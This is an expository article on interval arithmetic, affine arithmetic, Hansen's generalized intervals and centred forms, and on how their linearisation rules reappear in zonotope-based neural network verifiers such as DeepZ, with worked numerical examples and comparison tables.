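# Affine arithmetic and Taylor models as precursors of zonotope and symbolic bound propagation

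## Why interval bounds become too wide

Affine arithmetic and Taylor models bound the range of a computation whose inputs are uncertain. Their bounds are certain to contain every possible result, and both methods track how the quantities inside the computation depend on the same inputs. *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* (Comba and Stolfi, 1993) introduced affine arithmetic, which writes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns. From 1996 on, Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for its error. From 2018, researchers who wanted to prove properties of neural networks used very similar devices under the names zonotopes, symbolic intervals and linear relaxations. Which of these did they inherit from the older field, which did they derive again, and which were new?

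All of these methods try to repair the same older one, interval arithmetic, so its faults come first.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic means computing with ranges [a, b] in place of numbers. Ramon Moore formalised it in the 1960s, according to Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*. The four basic operations, as de Figueiredo (1996), in *Surface intersection using affine arithmetic*, writes them out, are:

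- addition, which adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- subtraction, which pairs each end of the first interval with the opposite end of the second: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- multiplication, whose result runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd
- division, which multiplies [a, b] by [1/d, 1/c] and is possible only if [c, d] does not contain 0

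If x lies in [2, 4] and y in [−3, 2], then x + y lies in [−1, 6] and xy in [−12, 8]. A program also rounds each lower endpoint down and each upper endpoint up, so that rounding error cannot exclude a true value. A bound is *sound* if it contains every value the computation can take. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the whole number line is a sound bound for any computation.

Interval bounds can become too wide when a variable occurs more than once in an expression. For example, if x is in [2, 5], x − x is always 0, but the interval subtraction rule gives [2 − 5, 5 − 2] = [−3, 3]. The rule uses only the two ranges and ignores that both belong to the same x, so it allows for the first x being 2 while the second is 5. Overestimation caused by treating related quantities as independent is called the *dependency problem*.

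Comba and Stolfi give a more typical example, x(10 − x) with x in [4, 6]. Here 10 − x also lies in [4, 6], so the product rule gives [16, 36]. The product could reach 36 only if both factors were 6, but they always add up to 10. The true range is [24, 25], so the computed interval is 20 times as wide as it should be.

Narrowing the input mostly does not fix this overestimation. Stolfi and de Figueiredo evaluate the same formula, x(10 − x), on [3, 5], where interval arithmetic gives [15, 35] and the true range is [21, 25]. On [3.9, 4.1] it gives [23.01, 25.01], and the true range is [23.79, 24.19]. Both bounds are five times too wide. Near x = 4, a small change in x affects the product through the factor x, at a rate of 10 − x = 6, and through the factor 10 − x, at a rate of −4. These effects partly cancel, so the true slope is 2, but interval arithmetic adds their magnitudes to get 10, which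 is five times as large.

At x = 5 the two effects cancel completely, and narrowing the input around that point increases the ratio of the interval result's width to the true range's width. For x in [5 − r, 5 + r], the interval result has width 20r and the true range has width r², so the ratio is 20/r. This gives the factor of 20 above, where r = 1, and a factor of 200 on [4.9, 5.1]. The interval result still shrinks from width 20 to width 2, which is why splitting the input into pieces helps.

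### How the errors multiply

A factor of five might be tolerable if it occurred once. In a chain of computations, where each step takes the previous step's interval as its input, Comba and Stolfi observe that the factors of the single steps tend to multiply. They call the result an "error explosion" and illustrate it with the function

g(x) = √(x² − x + 1/2) / √(x² + 1/2).

Anyone who applies g to a number, then to the result, and so on, soon arrives near 0.559, whatever the starting number. The intervals go the other way. Take x in [0.5, 0.75], one of the sixteen intervals on which Comba and Stolfi plot the function. Then x² lies in [0.25, 0.5625], and the expression under the upper root comes out as [0.25 − 0.75 + 0.5, 0.5625 − 0.5 + 0.5] = [0, 0.5625]. The numerator therefore lies in [0, 0.75], the denominator in [0.866, 1.031], and the quotient in [0, 0.866]. Repeating the procedure,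 and cutting off at 0 any range under a root that dips below it, gives these values, rounded to three decimals:

| Applications of g | True range | Interval result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.5, 0.75] | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 1 | [0.541, 0.577] | [0, 0.866] |
| 2 | [0.554, 0.563] | [0, 1.581] |
| 3 | [0.557, 0.560] | [0, 2.449] |
| 4 | [0.558, 0.559] | [0, 3.606] |

Every interval in the right-hand column is sound, but after four steps the interval is about 6,000 times too wide. Once the lower end is 0, the interval widens at every later step, because each step turns an upper end u into √(2u² + 1), which is more than 1.4 times u.

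### The wrapping effect

Interval arithmetic encloses the joint values of several quantities in a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. A set that lies at an angle fits badly into such a box. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give the example of a square rotated by 45 degrees, where the smallest such box is √2 times as wide as the original square. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, derives the factor cos α + sin α for a rotation by any angle α up to 90 degrees.

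If the computation keeps rotating the square by 45 degrees and enclosing each result in a new box, the box widens by a factor of √2 each time. After eight rotations the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect* recounts that people first encountered and named it when they used intervals to enclose the solutions of differential equations. Neumaier counts it as a special form of dependence. The square shows why, since the two coordinates of a point in the tilted square constrain each other and the box loses that constraint.

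The same thing happens with any linear map. If a matrix A acts on a box whose half-widths form the vector r, the smallest box around the image has half-widths |A|r, where |A| contains the absolute values of A's entries. Boxing the result after each of two steps gives half-widths |A||A|r, but the smallest box around the true image has half-widths |A²|r, which can be smaller because positive and negative terms may cancel in A². *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) considers the repeated step x → Ax + b. In exact arithmetic, it converges whenever the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1, but its interval version may diverge if the spectral radius of |A| is above 1.

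Suppose each step rotates the square by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth. The two spectral radii are then 0.9 and about 1.27. After ten steps, the square is 35% of its original width, but the box around it is 11 times that original width.

### What a network verifier has to prove

A *feedforward* neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result z. In many networks that function is the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

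Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance of the usual verification task as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The input condition is typically a box, for example one that lets each pixel of an image change by up to a small amount ε. The output condition is then a bound, for example that the correct class scores higher than every other class. A verifier has to prove that the bound holds for every input in the box, or find an input that violates it.

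Testing inputs one by one can't settle the question because there are too many of them. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images. Verification therefore needs sound bounds, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A bound that is too wide only leaves the question open, but an unsound one can lead to a wrong answer that cancels the points from fifteen correct ones.

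The cheapest way to get sound bounds is to run interval arithmetic through the network layer by layer. Verification researchers call this *interval bound propagation*, and *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes it as a simple application of interval arithmetic, at the price of four evaluations of the network. For a layer z = Wx + b with x between the lower bounds x_lo and the upper bounds x_hi, the lower bound on z is

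z_lo = W⁺x_lo + W⁻x_hi + b,

where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Exchanging x_lo and x_hi gives the upper bound. ReLU never decreases, so its output range is simply [max(0, z_lo), max(0, z_hi)].

The bounds on z also affect how accurately methods that track dependence can represent a ReLU. If z is always at or below 0, the neuron's output is always 0; if z is always at or above 0, the output is always z. In both cases the neuron is *stable*, and its ReLU is linear over that range. An *unstable* ReLU has a range that includes both negative and positive values, so the kink at 0 lies inside it and no single linear function describes the output exactly. Plain intervals lose the dependence between input and output whether or not the neuron is stable. For an unstable ReLU, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) shows that they admit every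 input-output pair in a rectangle, although the true pairs lie on a bent line.

A deep network is thus a long chain like the one that made the bounds on g explode. All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so their values depend on each other, but the next layer's interval rule treats them as independent. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) calculate how much this widens the bounds for a simplified network without ReLUs, where each of k layers is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) of n-dimensional space. Starting from a box of half-width 1, the smallest box around the final output has a half-width of about √(2n/π), however many layers there are. Layer-by-layer intervals give about (√(2n/π))ᵏ. With 100 neurons per layer and five layers, the smallest box has a half-width of about 8, while layer-by-layer intervals give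 about 32,000.

In real networks, unlike random rotations, interval width depends a good deal on training. On conventionally trained image classifiers, Krukowski and colleagues found that even moderate input changes led to class-probability intervals of width 1, the full range from 0 to 1. Networks trained with interval bounds had much narrower intervals, but training with larger input ranges made good accuracy harder to reach. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures the loss of precision by tightness, the half-width of the smallest possible output box divided by the half-width of the box that layer-by-layer intervals produce. The intervals are exact when tightness is 1 and become arbitrarily wide relative to the smallest box as tightness approaches 0.

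### A network small enough to check by hand

The whole difficulty already appears in a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, the opening part of an example that Singh and colleagues use:

- x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1]
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

The true range of y is [0, 2]. The output is never negative, and it is 0 at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0, where both ReLUs receive −1. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. The input x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y = 2, and y takes every value between 0 and 2 because it varies continuously over the input square.

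Interval arithmetic puts both z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. Each ReLU output then lies in [0, 2], and their sum in [0, 4]. A verifier could not prove y ≤ 3 with this bound, even though y always stays well below 3.

Before the final addition, each interval was exact for the single quantity it bounded. z₁ takes all values in [−2, 2], and ReLU(z₁) takes all values in [0, 2]. But the intervals lost the relationship between z₁ and z₂. The first layer rotates the input square by 45 degrees and enlarges it, producing a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The intervals replace this diamond with the box around it, which has twice the area. An output of 4 would require z₁ = z₂ = 2, which is a corner of the box that lies outside the diamond.

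## Affine forms: remembering shared uncertainty

Affine arithmetic gives each uncertain quantity a formula in place of a range. An *affine form* for a quantity x is

x̂ = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ,

where x₀ is the central value, the coefficients x₁ to xₙ are known numbers, and each *noise symbol* εᵢ is an unknown between −1 and 1. Every symbol stands for one source of uncertainty. Some sources are there from the start, in the inputs, and others arise when the computation approximates something. If two forms contain the same symbol, their quantities depend on each other, and the relative signs of the two coefficients tell whether that symbol moves them in the same direction or in opposite ones.

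### From intervals to forms and back

An input known only to lie in [a, b] becomes the affine form (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)εₖ, where εₖ is a symbol that no other form contains yet. Converting a form to an interval gives [x₀ − r, x₀ + r], where r = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|. This is the smallest interval that contains every value of the form, but it does not record the symbols. A program that converted a form to an interval and back during a computation would therefore replace the form's symbols with a new one and lose every link to the other quantities.

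Linear operations on affine forms work coefficient by coefficient. The form of αx + βy + ζ has the central value αx₀ + βy₀ + ζ and the coefficients αxᵢ + βyᵢ. For x in [2, 5], the form is 3.5 + 1.5ε₁, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3]. Likewise, (x + y) − x gives y, and 3x − x gives 2x. Linear operations are exact except for rounding errors, which need a small extra term of their own.

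This coefficient-wise subtraction is sound only if a single assignment of values to all the noise symbols makes every form equal to the true value of its quantity. Stolfi and de Figueiredo call this condition, which must hold at any moment between operations, the fundamental invariant of affine arithmetic. Suppose a program read in two unrelated quantities, both known to lie in [4, 6], and wrote both as 5 + ε₁. Each form would contain its quantity's true value, but their difference would be 0, even though the true values might be 4 and 6. The invariant fails in that case because ε₁ would have to be both −1 and 1.

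Rump and Kashiwagi state the same condition in a form that suits proofs. For any values of the existing symbols, each operation must keep those values unchanged, and there must be a value of the new symbol that makes the result exact. If every operation satisfies this condition, so does the whole computation.

### Multiplication

A nonlinear operation turns affine forms into something that is no longer affine. The remedy is to choose a linear function of the symbols that stays close to the true result, and to add a term zₖεₖ with a new symbol, where zₖ is at least as large as the greatest possible error. For square roots, reciprocals and ReLUs, choosing that linear function takes some thought, which the next section goes into. For a product, most of it falls out of the algebra:

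x̂ŷ = x₀y₀ + Σ(x₀yᵢ + y₀xᵢ)εᵢ + Q, with Q = (Σxᵢεᵢ)(Σyᵢεᵢ).

Only Q is nonlinear. Its two factors have absolute values of at most u = Σ|xᵢ| and v = Σ|yᵢ|, respectively, so a quick rule replaces Q with uvεₖ.

In the earlier example, x(10 − x) with x in [4, 6], the factors are 5 + ε₁ and 5 − ε₁. The linear terms −5ε₁ and 5ε₁ cancel, leaving the quadratic term Q = −ε₁². Under the quick rule, Q can be anything from −1 to 1, so the result is 25 + ε₂, or [24, 26]. But the exact range of −ε₁² is only [−1, 0]. In general, if the exact range of Q is [p, q], the best replacement for Q is (p + q)/2 + ((q − p)/2)εₖ. Here the product becomes 24.5 + 0.5ε₂, or [24, 25], which is its true range.

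The other input ranges from the previous section show how the error behaves when the input narrows:

| x in | True range | Intervals | Affine, quick rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 6] | [24, 25] | [16, 36] | [24, 26] |
| [3, 5] | [21, 25] | [15, 35] | [21, 27] |
| [3.9, 4.1] | [23.79, 24.19] | [23.01, 25.01] | [23.79, 24.21] |

Around x = 4, the intervals stay five times too wide, but the affine result is 1.5 times too wide on [3, 5] and only 1.05 times on [3.9, 4.1], because uv shrinks with the square of the input's width while the linear part shrinks in proportion to it. Every step of a long chain benefits from this, and Comba and Stolfi estimate that halving the input widths improves the relative accuracy of the final result by a factor roughly exponential in the chain's length. Narrowing the input doesn't bring the same improvement around a point where the function's slope is zero. Around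 x = 5, the true range has width r² and the quick rule's has width 2r², so the affine result stays twice too wide. That is still far better than the factor of 20/r for intervals.

The quick rule's range for Q can be four times as wide as the exact one, although Comba and Stolfi say it is at most twice as wide. In the small network from the previous section, with x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, the two neurons receive z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂. Their product is ε₁² − ε₂², which lies in [−1, 1], but the quick rule gives [−4, 4], no better than interval arithmetic. Rump and Kashiwagi describe a rule that collects like terms before taking absolute values, which gives exactly [−1, 1] here.

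The exact range of Q can also be computed. Comba and Stolfi mention a method that takes on the order of m log m steps for m nonzero coefficients. *A new algorithm for Chebyshev minimum-error multiplication of reduced affine forms* (Skalna and Hladík, 2017) reduces this to linear time for forms that keep all their accumulated errors in one term. Skalna and Hladík report significant improvements on many numerical problems, but Rump and Kashiwagi found the practical gain limited, since the linear terms dominate unless the central values are small compared with the deviations.

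### What a new noise symbol leaves out

Comba and Stolfi illustrate multiplication with (10 + x + r)(10 − x + s), where x lies in [−2, 2] and r and s in [−1, 1]. In affine form the factors are 10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ and 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₃. The influence of x cancels in the linear part, and the quick rule gives

100 + 10ε₂ + 10ε₃ + 9ε₄,

which is [71, 129]. Intervals put both factors in [7, 13] and the product in [49, 169]. With the exact range of the quadratic part, [−9, 1], the affine result tightens to [71, 121].

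Comba and Stolfi also give [71, 121] as the true range, but its lower end should be 77. The product increases with both r and s, so it is smallest when both are −1. It then equals (9 + x)(9 − x) = 81 − x², which is at least 81 − 4 = 77.

The missing six units illustrate the one kind of information that affine arithmetic loses. To reach 71, the linear part must contribute −20, which requires ε₂ = ε₃ = −1, and the quadratic part must contribute −9, which requires ε₂ and ε₃ to have opposite signs. These conditions cannot both hold. The new symbol ε₄ stands for a function of ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, but the form does not record which function, and every later step treats ε₄ as independent. Stolfi and de Figueiredo therefore use the size of the new coefficient to measure the information that an operation loses.

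After that, however, affine arithmetic tracks the error just as it tracks an input. Comba and Stolfi describe computing u = x/y, then v = √u, then u − v. The division's error has its own symbol, which appears in both u and v, so part of the error cancels in the subtraction, whereas interval arithmetic would add the two contributions.

Computing a subexpression twice only wastes time in ordinary or interval arithmetic, but in affine arithmetic it also loses accuracy, because each computation gives its error a new symbol. For example, x² occurs twice in (x² + 1)/(x² − 1). Let x lie in [2, 4], so that x̂ = 3 + ε₁. If the program computes x² once, as 9 + 6ε₁ + ε₂, the numerator and denominator differ by exactly 2. If it computes x² again with a new error symbol ε₃, the difference becomes 2 + ε₂ − ε₃, which lies anywhere in [0, 4]. This range is still narrower than the [−10, 14] that interval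 arithmetic gives, because the 6ε₁ terms cancel.

Affine arithmetic can give a wider range than interval arithmetic. Squaring 2 + ε₁, a quantity in [1, 3], by the quick rule gives 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₂, whose range is [−1, 9]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [1, 9]. Rump and Kashiwagi point out that a program that next divides by this square has to stop, because the affine range contains 0. Their remedy, which they trace to an earlier monograph by de Figueiredo and Stolfi, is to store an ordinary interval with each affine form and intersect the two ranges.

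Messine's *Extensions of Affine Arithmetic* addresses the same weakness within the affine form itself, by adding one noise symbol that ranges over [0, 1] and another over [−1, 0]. Squares then contribute error on one side only, so x(10 − x) over [4, 6] evaluates to [24, 25] without searching for the exact range of Q.

### The joint range is a zonotope

Several forms together say more than their separate ranges. Comba and Stolfi use the pair

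x̂ = 10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄
ŷ = 20 − 3ε₁ + ε₃ + 4ε₄.

Separately, x lies in [6, 14] and y in [12, 28]. But ε₁ and ε₄ occur in both forms with opposite signs, so a high x tends to go with a low y. The coefficients of each symbol form a vector, called its *generator*: (2, −3) for ε₁, (1, 0) for ε₂, (0, 1) for ε₃ and (−1, 4) for ε₄. Every possible pair (x, y) is the centre (10, 20) plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by some number between −1 and 1.

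Each generator g defines a segment from −g to g, and the set consists of all sums of the centre and one point from each segment, known as a Minkowski sum. The four symbols range over a four-dimensional cube, and the forms project that cube onto the plane to give the same set. Such a set is called a *zonotope*. It is convex and symmetric about its centre, and in the plane each generator contributes one pair of parallel sides, unless two generators are parallel and share a pair. This zonotope is an octagon with an area of 64, half that of the 8 by 16 rectangle given by the intervals.

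With many quantities, a zonotope can have an enormous number of corners. Fortunately, finding the range of a linear function over it does not require listing them. Write a point as p = c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₙgₙ, where c is the centre, and let a be the vector of the function's coefficients. Then

a·p = a·c + ε₁(a·g₁) + … + εₙ(a·gₙ).

Each symbol varies freely, so the sum is largest when every εᵢ has the same sign as a·gᵢ and smallest when every sign is reversed. The exact range is

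a·c ± (|a·g₁| + … + |a·gₙ|).

For x + y in the example, a = (1, 1), a·c = 30, and the four products are −1, 1, 1 and 3. So x + y lies in [24, 36], whereas interval arithmetic would give [18, 42].

The same calculation applies to a linear layer of a neural network. A layer z = Wx + b maps the centre c to Wc + b and each generator g to Wg, so the output is also a zonotope and is the exact image of the input zonotope. In the small network, the generators of the input square are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first layer maps them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which span the diamond that the box had overestimated. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2ε₁, the range of the sum is [−2, 2], whereas the box gave [−4, 4]. The two ReLUs come next, and they are the first step at which affine arithmetic is no longer exact on this network.

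The linear layer's output is exact only for the zonotope it receives, so if an earlier ReLU has made that zonotope too large, the layer passes on the excess. In a chain of only linear layers, the wrapping effect disappears. For the five random rotations of a 100-dimensional box, where layer-by-layer intervals gave half-widths of about 32,000, affine forms would give the correct value of about 8.

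Rump and Kashiwagi plot a smaller case, applying the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5) seven times to the square [−1, 1]². The affine sets rotate and shrink. After the seventh step, the smallest box around the set has half-widths of 0.54 and 0.44. Replacing the set with its smallest enclosing box at every step would give half-widths of 4.5 and 3.2.

### Hansen's earlier arithmetic and centred forms

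The idea of keeping linear terms and bounding only the rest predates 1993. In *A generalized interval arithmetic*, Hansen (1975) proposed a method that reduces the overestimation of interval arithmetic to a second-order effect, and called its rules for multiplication and division tentative. Hansen (1993) restated the rules in *Computing Zeros of Functions Using Generalized Interval Arithmetic* and noted that the 1975 paper also showed how to reduce the wrapping effect of rotations.

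Hansen writes each input as its midpoint plus an unknown uᵢ in [−sᵢ, sᵢ], and each later quantity as

A₀ + A₁u₁ + … + Aₙuₙ,

where the coefficients Aᵢ are intervals. So the unknowns are those of the inputs and nothing else. When a multiplication produces a square uᵢ², Hansen's rule replaces it by [0, sᵢ²] and adds that to A₀. When it produces a mixed product uᵢuⱼ, the rule replaces one of the two unknowns by its range and leaves the other in place, so that the coefficient of the remaining one widens. Which of the two to replace is, in general, not obvious.

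Hansen's example is (1 + x₁x₂)/(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ in [0.8, 1] and x₂ in [1, 1.2]. Ordinary intervals give [0.818, 1.223], and generalized intervals give [0.978, 1.012]. The true range is [0.98, 1], so generalized intervals reduce the overestimation of its width from a factor of 20 to less than 2.

Hansen's rules put errors into the interval coefficients, whereas affine arithmetic gives each error its own symbol. De Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002), in *Affine Arithmetic*, note that as a result linear operations are no longer exact and the method does not exploit direct correlations between intermediate values. Once a coefficient is an interval, subtracting it from itself no longer gives 0, so the dependency problem that Hansen removed from the inputs returns among the errors, at a smaller scale. Wrapping also returns, because repeated rotations enlarge errors held in interval coefficients, just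 as they enlarged the boxed square, while errors with their own symbols keep their true size.

*Centred forms* are another way to get second-order accuracy. They use the identity f(x) = f(z) + s(x)(x − z), where z is usually the midpoint of the input range X and s(x) is the slope of the line joining the graph's points at z and x. A program bounds s(x) over X with intervals and multiplies the result by X − z. The derivative can replace the slope, but its range is generally wider. For f(x) = x⁴, Hansen compares the slope z³ + z²x + zx² + x³ with the derivative, which amounts to x³ + x³ + x³ + x³. The derivative has the wider range because all of its factors vary, including those that are fixed at z in the slope.

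For a single product of two linear factors, a slope-based centred form gives exactly the same range as the affine quick rule. If each input is scaled to run from −1 to 1, the interval for each slope has the affine coefficient as its midpoint, and the half-widths of these intervals add up to the same uv. The methods part company when errors meet again later, as the last line of this comparison shows:

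| Expression | True range | Intervals | Centred form | Hansen | Affine, quick rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(10 − x), x in [4, 6] | [24, 25] | [16, 36] | [24, 26] | [24, 25] | [24, 26] |
| (10 + x + r)(10 − x + s) | [77, 121] | [49, 169] | [71, 129] | [71, 125] | [71, 129] |
| (x² + 1) − (x² − 1), x in [2, 4] | 2 | [−10, 14] | [0, 4] | [1, 3] | 2 |

Hansen's method does better than the quick rule on the first two lines because it uses the fact that squares are never negative. Neumaier estimates that, in first-order methods, treating squares this way halves the second-order part of the width for one variable, but typically reduces it by only a fraction 1/(2n) for n variables, which is half a percent for a hundred inputs.

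### Was affine arithmetic ever tested against its rivals?

In a review published in October 2002, Neumaier was unenthusiastic about affine arithmetic. He placed it somewhere between Taylor forms and zonotopes and granted that it perhaps reduced wrapping, but objected that it had been compared numerically only with naive interval evaluation. Nobody had compared it with centred forms based on slopes, he argued, so its merits were impossible to judge. The objection was fair, since the factors of 5 and 20 in affine arithmetic's favour are all measured against naive evaluation, which Hansen had improved on in 1975. A year later, Stolfi and de Figueiredo conceded that a systematic comparison with the other first-order methods was still lacking, though they thought affine arithmetic had a wider range of applications and was more convenient to program.

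*Comparison of interval methods for plotting algebraic curves* (Martin, Shou and colleagues, 2002) partly answered the complaint in the same year. It tested many ways of bounding a polynomial in two variables while subdividing a rectangle to find where the polynomial is zero. Affine arithmetic and the interval centred form performed similarly, and both were generally more accurate and efficient than interval evaluation of the polynomial written out in powers. Messine tested extended affine forms in global optimization, also on polynomials, and found that they often gave tighter bounds than centred forms that use bounds on the derivative. Messine's tests did not include centred forms that use slopes, so the comparison Neumaier preferred had still not been made.

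In one example, Rump and Kashiwagi write (x − 3)⁸ out as a sum of nine terms and evaluate it for x within 0.0001 of 4, where the true range is [0.9992, 1.0008]. Plain intervals give [−657.8, 659.8], and affine arithmetic, in its better setting, gives [0.978, 1.026]. A centred form around 4, with the slope bounded term by term, gives about [0.966, 1.034]. The centred form's range is about 1.4 times as wide as the affine range, while the plain interval range is more than 27,000 times as wide.

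All of these tests concern the range of one polynomial in a few variables, where the two methods can differ only a little. A long computation in which intermediate errors recombine, as in the last line of the comparison table, would be a more interesting test, but little evidence on this case has been published. Rump and Kashiwagi do run long iterations, but again compare mainly against ordinary intervals. Panchekha, in *Affine Arithmetic and Error Taylor Series*, reports from experience that tools based on affine arithmetic are less precise than tools that give each error symbol an expression as its coefficient instead of a number. This remark is informal and concerns a different alternative to affine arithmetic, so Neumaier's question about slopes remains only partly answered.

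## Replacing a nonlinear function by a line and an error band

In the small network, affine arithmetic is exact up to the two ReLUs. Each ReLU acts on a single neuron's input, so a verifier needs only one more rule, for functions of one variable, and never has to multiply two affine forms. *Spelunking the Deep* (2022), which applies affine arithmetic to networks that represent surfaces, omits multiplication for this reason.

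### A slope, an offset and an error

Let x be a quantity with affine form x̂ and range [a, b], and let f be the function to apply. The rule is to choose a line px + q and a number Δ such that

|f(x) − (px + q)| ≤ Δ for every x in [a, b],

and to return px̂ + q + Δεₖ, where εₖ is a new noise symbol for the error, as in multiplication. The old symbols stay, each with p times its old coefficient.

Only the slope p has to be chosen. For a given p, the difference f(x) − px has a smallest and a largest value on [a, b]. The best offset q is the midpoint of these two values, and the error Δ is half the distance between them. With p = 0, q and Δ are the midpoint and half-width of f's range on [a, b], which is interval arithmetic with a fresh symbol.

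Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate the rule with √x for x̂ = 1 + 0.75ε₁, which lies in [0.25, 1.75]. The line 0.5x + 0.4 with an error of 0.15 is sound there, but the error is larger than necessary. The difference √x − 0.5x ranges from 0.375 (at x = 0.25) to 0.5 (at x = 1), so changing the offset to 0.4375 reduces the error to 0.0625 with the same slope.

### The line with the smallest error

The *Chebyshev approximation* is the line whose greatest error on [a, b] is as small as possible. If f is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points, the Chebyshev line has the slope of the chord between the two ends:

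p = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).

With this slope, f(x) − px has the same value at a and at b. It is convex too, so this shared value is its largest, and its smallest value is at the point ξ where f has slope p. Hence

q = (f(a) + f(ξ) − p(a + ξ)) / 2 and Δ = (f(a) − f(ξ) + p(ξ − a)) / 2.

No other line has a smaller maximum error. The function lies Δ above the line at a, Δ below it at ξ and Δ above it at b. A line with a smaller error would have to run above this one at a, below it at ξ and above it at b, which is impossible because two distinct lines cross at most once.

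For a concave function such as √x, the same argument applies with the upper and lower bounding lines swapped. On [0.25, 1.75] the slope is 0.5486, ξ is 0.831 and the offset is 0.4093. The error is 0.0464 (Stolfi and de Figueiredo print 0.0466), so the result is 0.9579 + 0.4114ε₁ + 0.0464ε₂.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo also describe the choice geometrically. The forms for x and f(x) together confine the pair (x, f(x)) to a parallelogram with two vertical sides of length 2Δ. Its area is 2Δ(b − a), and b − a is given, so the line with the smallest error also gives the parallelogram with the smallest area. Fifteen years later, this area was the starting point for a network verifier.

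### Keeping the output range

A Chebyshev band can extend beyond the range of the function. For √x above, the affine form has the range [0.5, 1.416], although √x never exceeds 1.323 there. With reciprocals, the excess can make a later operation fail. On [1, 9], the Chebyshev line for 1/x is −x/9 + 8/9 with an error of 2/9, so the affine form ranges from −1/3 to 1. A program that next takes a logarithm has to stop, even though 1/x is positive on the whole interval.

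The *min-range approximation* avoids this. Suppose f is increasing, and let p be the smallest slope that f has anywhere on [a, b]. Then f(x) − px never decreases, so its smallest value is at a and its largest at b, which gives

q = (f(a) + f(b) − p(a + b)) / 2 and Δ = (f(b) − f(a) − p(b − a)) / 2.

The lower edge of this band starts at f(a) and the upper edge ends at f(b), so the output range is exactly [f(a), f(b)]. Any slope between 0 and p would also preserve the range, but p gives the smallest error. For a decreasing function, p is the slope closest to 0, and Δ is the absolute value of the same expression.

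The price is a larger error and a weaker link to the input, as the two approximations that Rump and Kashiwagi compute for 1/x on [1, 9] make clear:

| | Slope | Error | Output range | Share of the half-width that comes from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | −0.111 | 0.222 | [−0.333, 1] | 67% |
| Min-range | −0.012 | 0.395 | [0.111, 1] | 11% |

The min-range form gives the tighter range if the computation ends here. But 89% of its half-width comes from a new symbol, so in any later steps that part can't cancel against other quantities that depend on x.

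Lecture slides from IMPA, the Brazilian mathematics institute where de Figueiredo worked, describe the choice as minimising the error or minimising the range, and note that the error is quadratic in the input's width either way. On narrow ranges, the min-range error is typically about four times the Chebyshev error. For x² on a positive range of width w, the min-range error is w²/2 and the Chebyshev error is w²/8. *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package*, written for the Matlab toolbox INTLAB, presents the two as modes the user can switch between.

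### The same rule for ReLU

ReLU is convex, so the Chebyshev construction applies to it directly. Take an unstable ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u], with l below 0 and u above 0. The chord runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope

p = u / (u − l).

ReLU has no point with exactly this slope, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, so z = 0 takes the place of ξ. The difference ReLU(z) − pz is 0 at the kink and −ul/(u − l) at both ends. The offset and the error therefore have the same value:

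q = Δ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

The band lies between the line pz, which passes through the kink, and the chord p(z − l) above it. Its output range is [pl, u]. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is negative, and ReLU outputs are never negative.

Min-range does not help with an unstable ReLU. The smallest slope is 0, so the method returns u/2 with an error of u/2, which is the interval [0, u] with no linear dependence on the input.

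*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, a verifier that passes zonotopes through a network. For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ applies exactly the Chebyshev rule, returning pẑ + μ + με_new with p = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

They derive the line by minimizing the area of the band. They consider bands of any slope λ between 0 and 1, with the lower edge λz. If λ is at most u/(u − l), the lowest valid upper edge passes through (u, u), and the parallelogram has area (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For larger λ, the upper edge passes through (l, 0) instead, and the area is −λl(u − l), which grows with λ. The minimum is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), where the area is −ul. Minimizing the area is equivalent to minimizing the error, so the result is the Chebyshev line.

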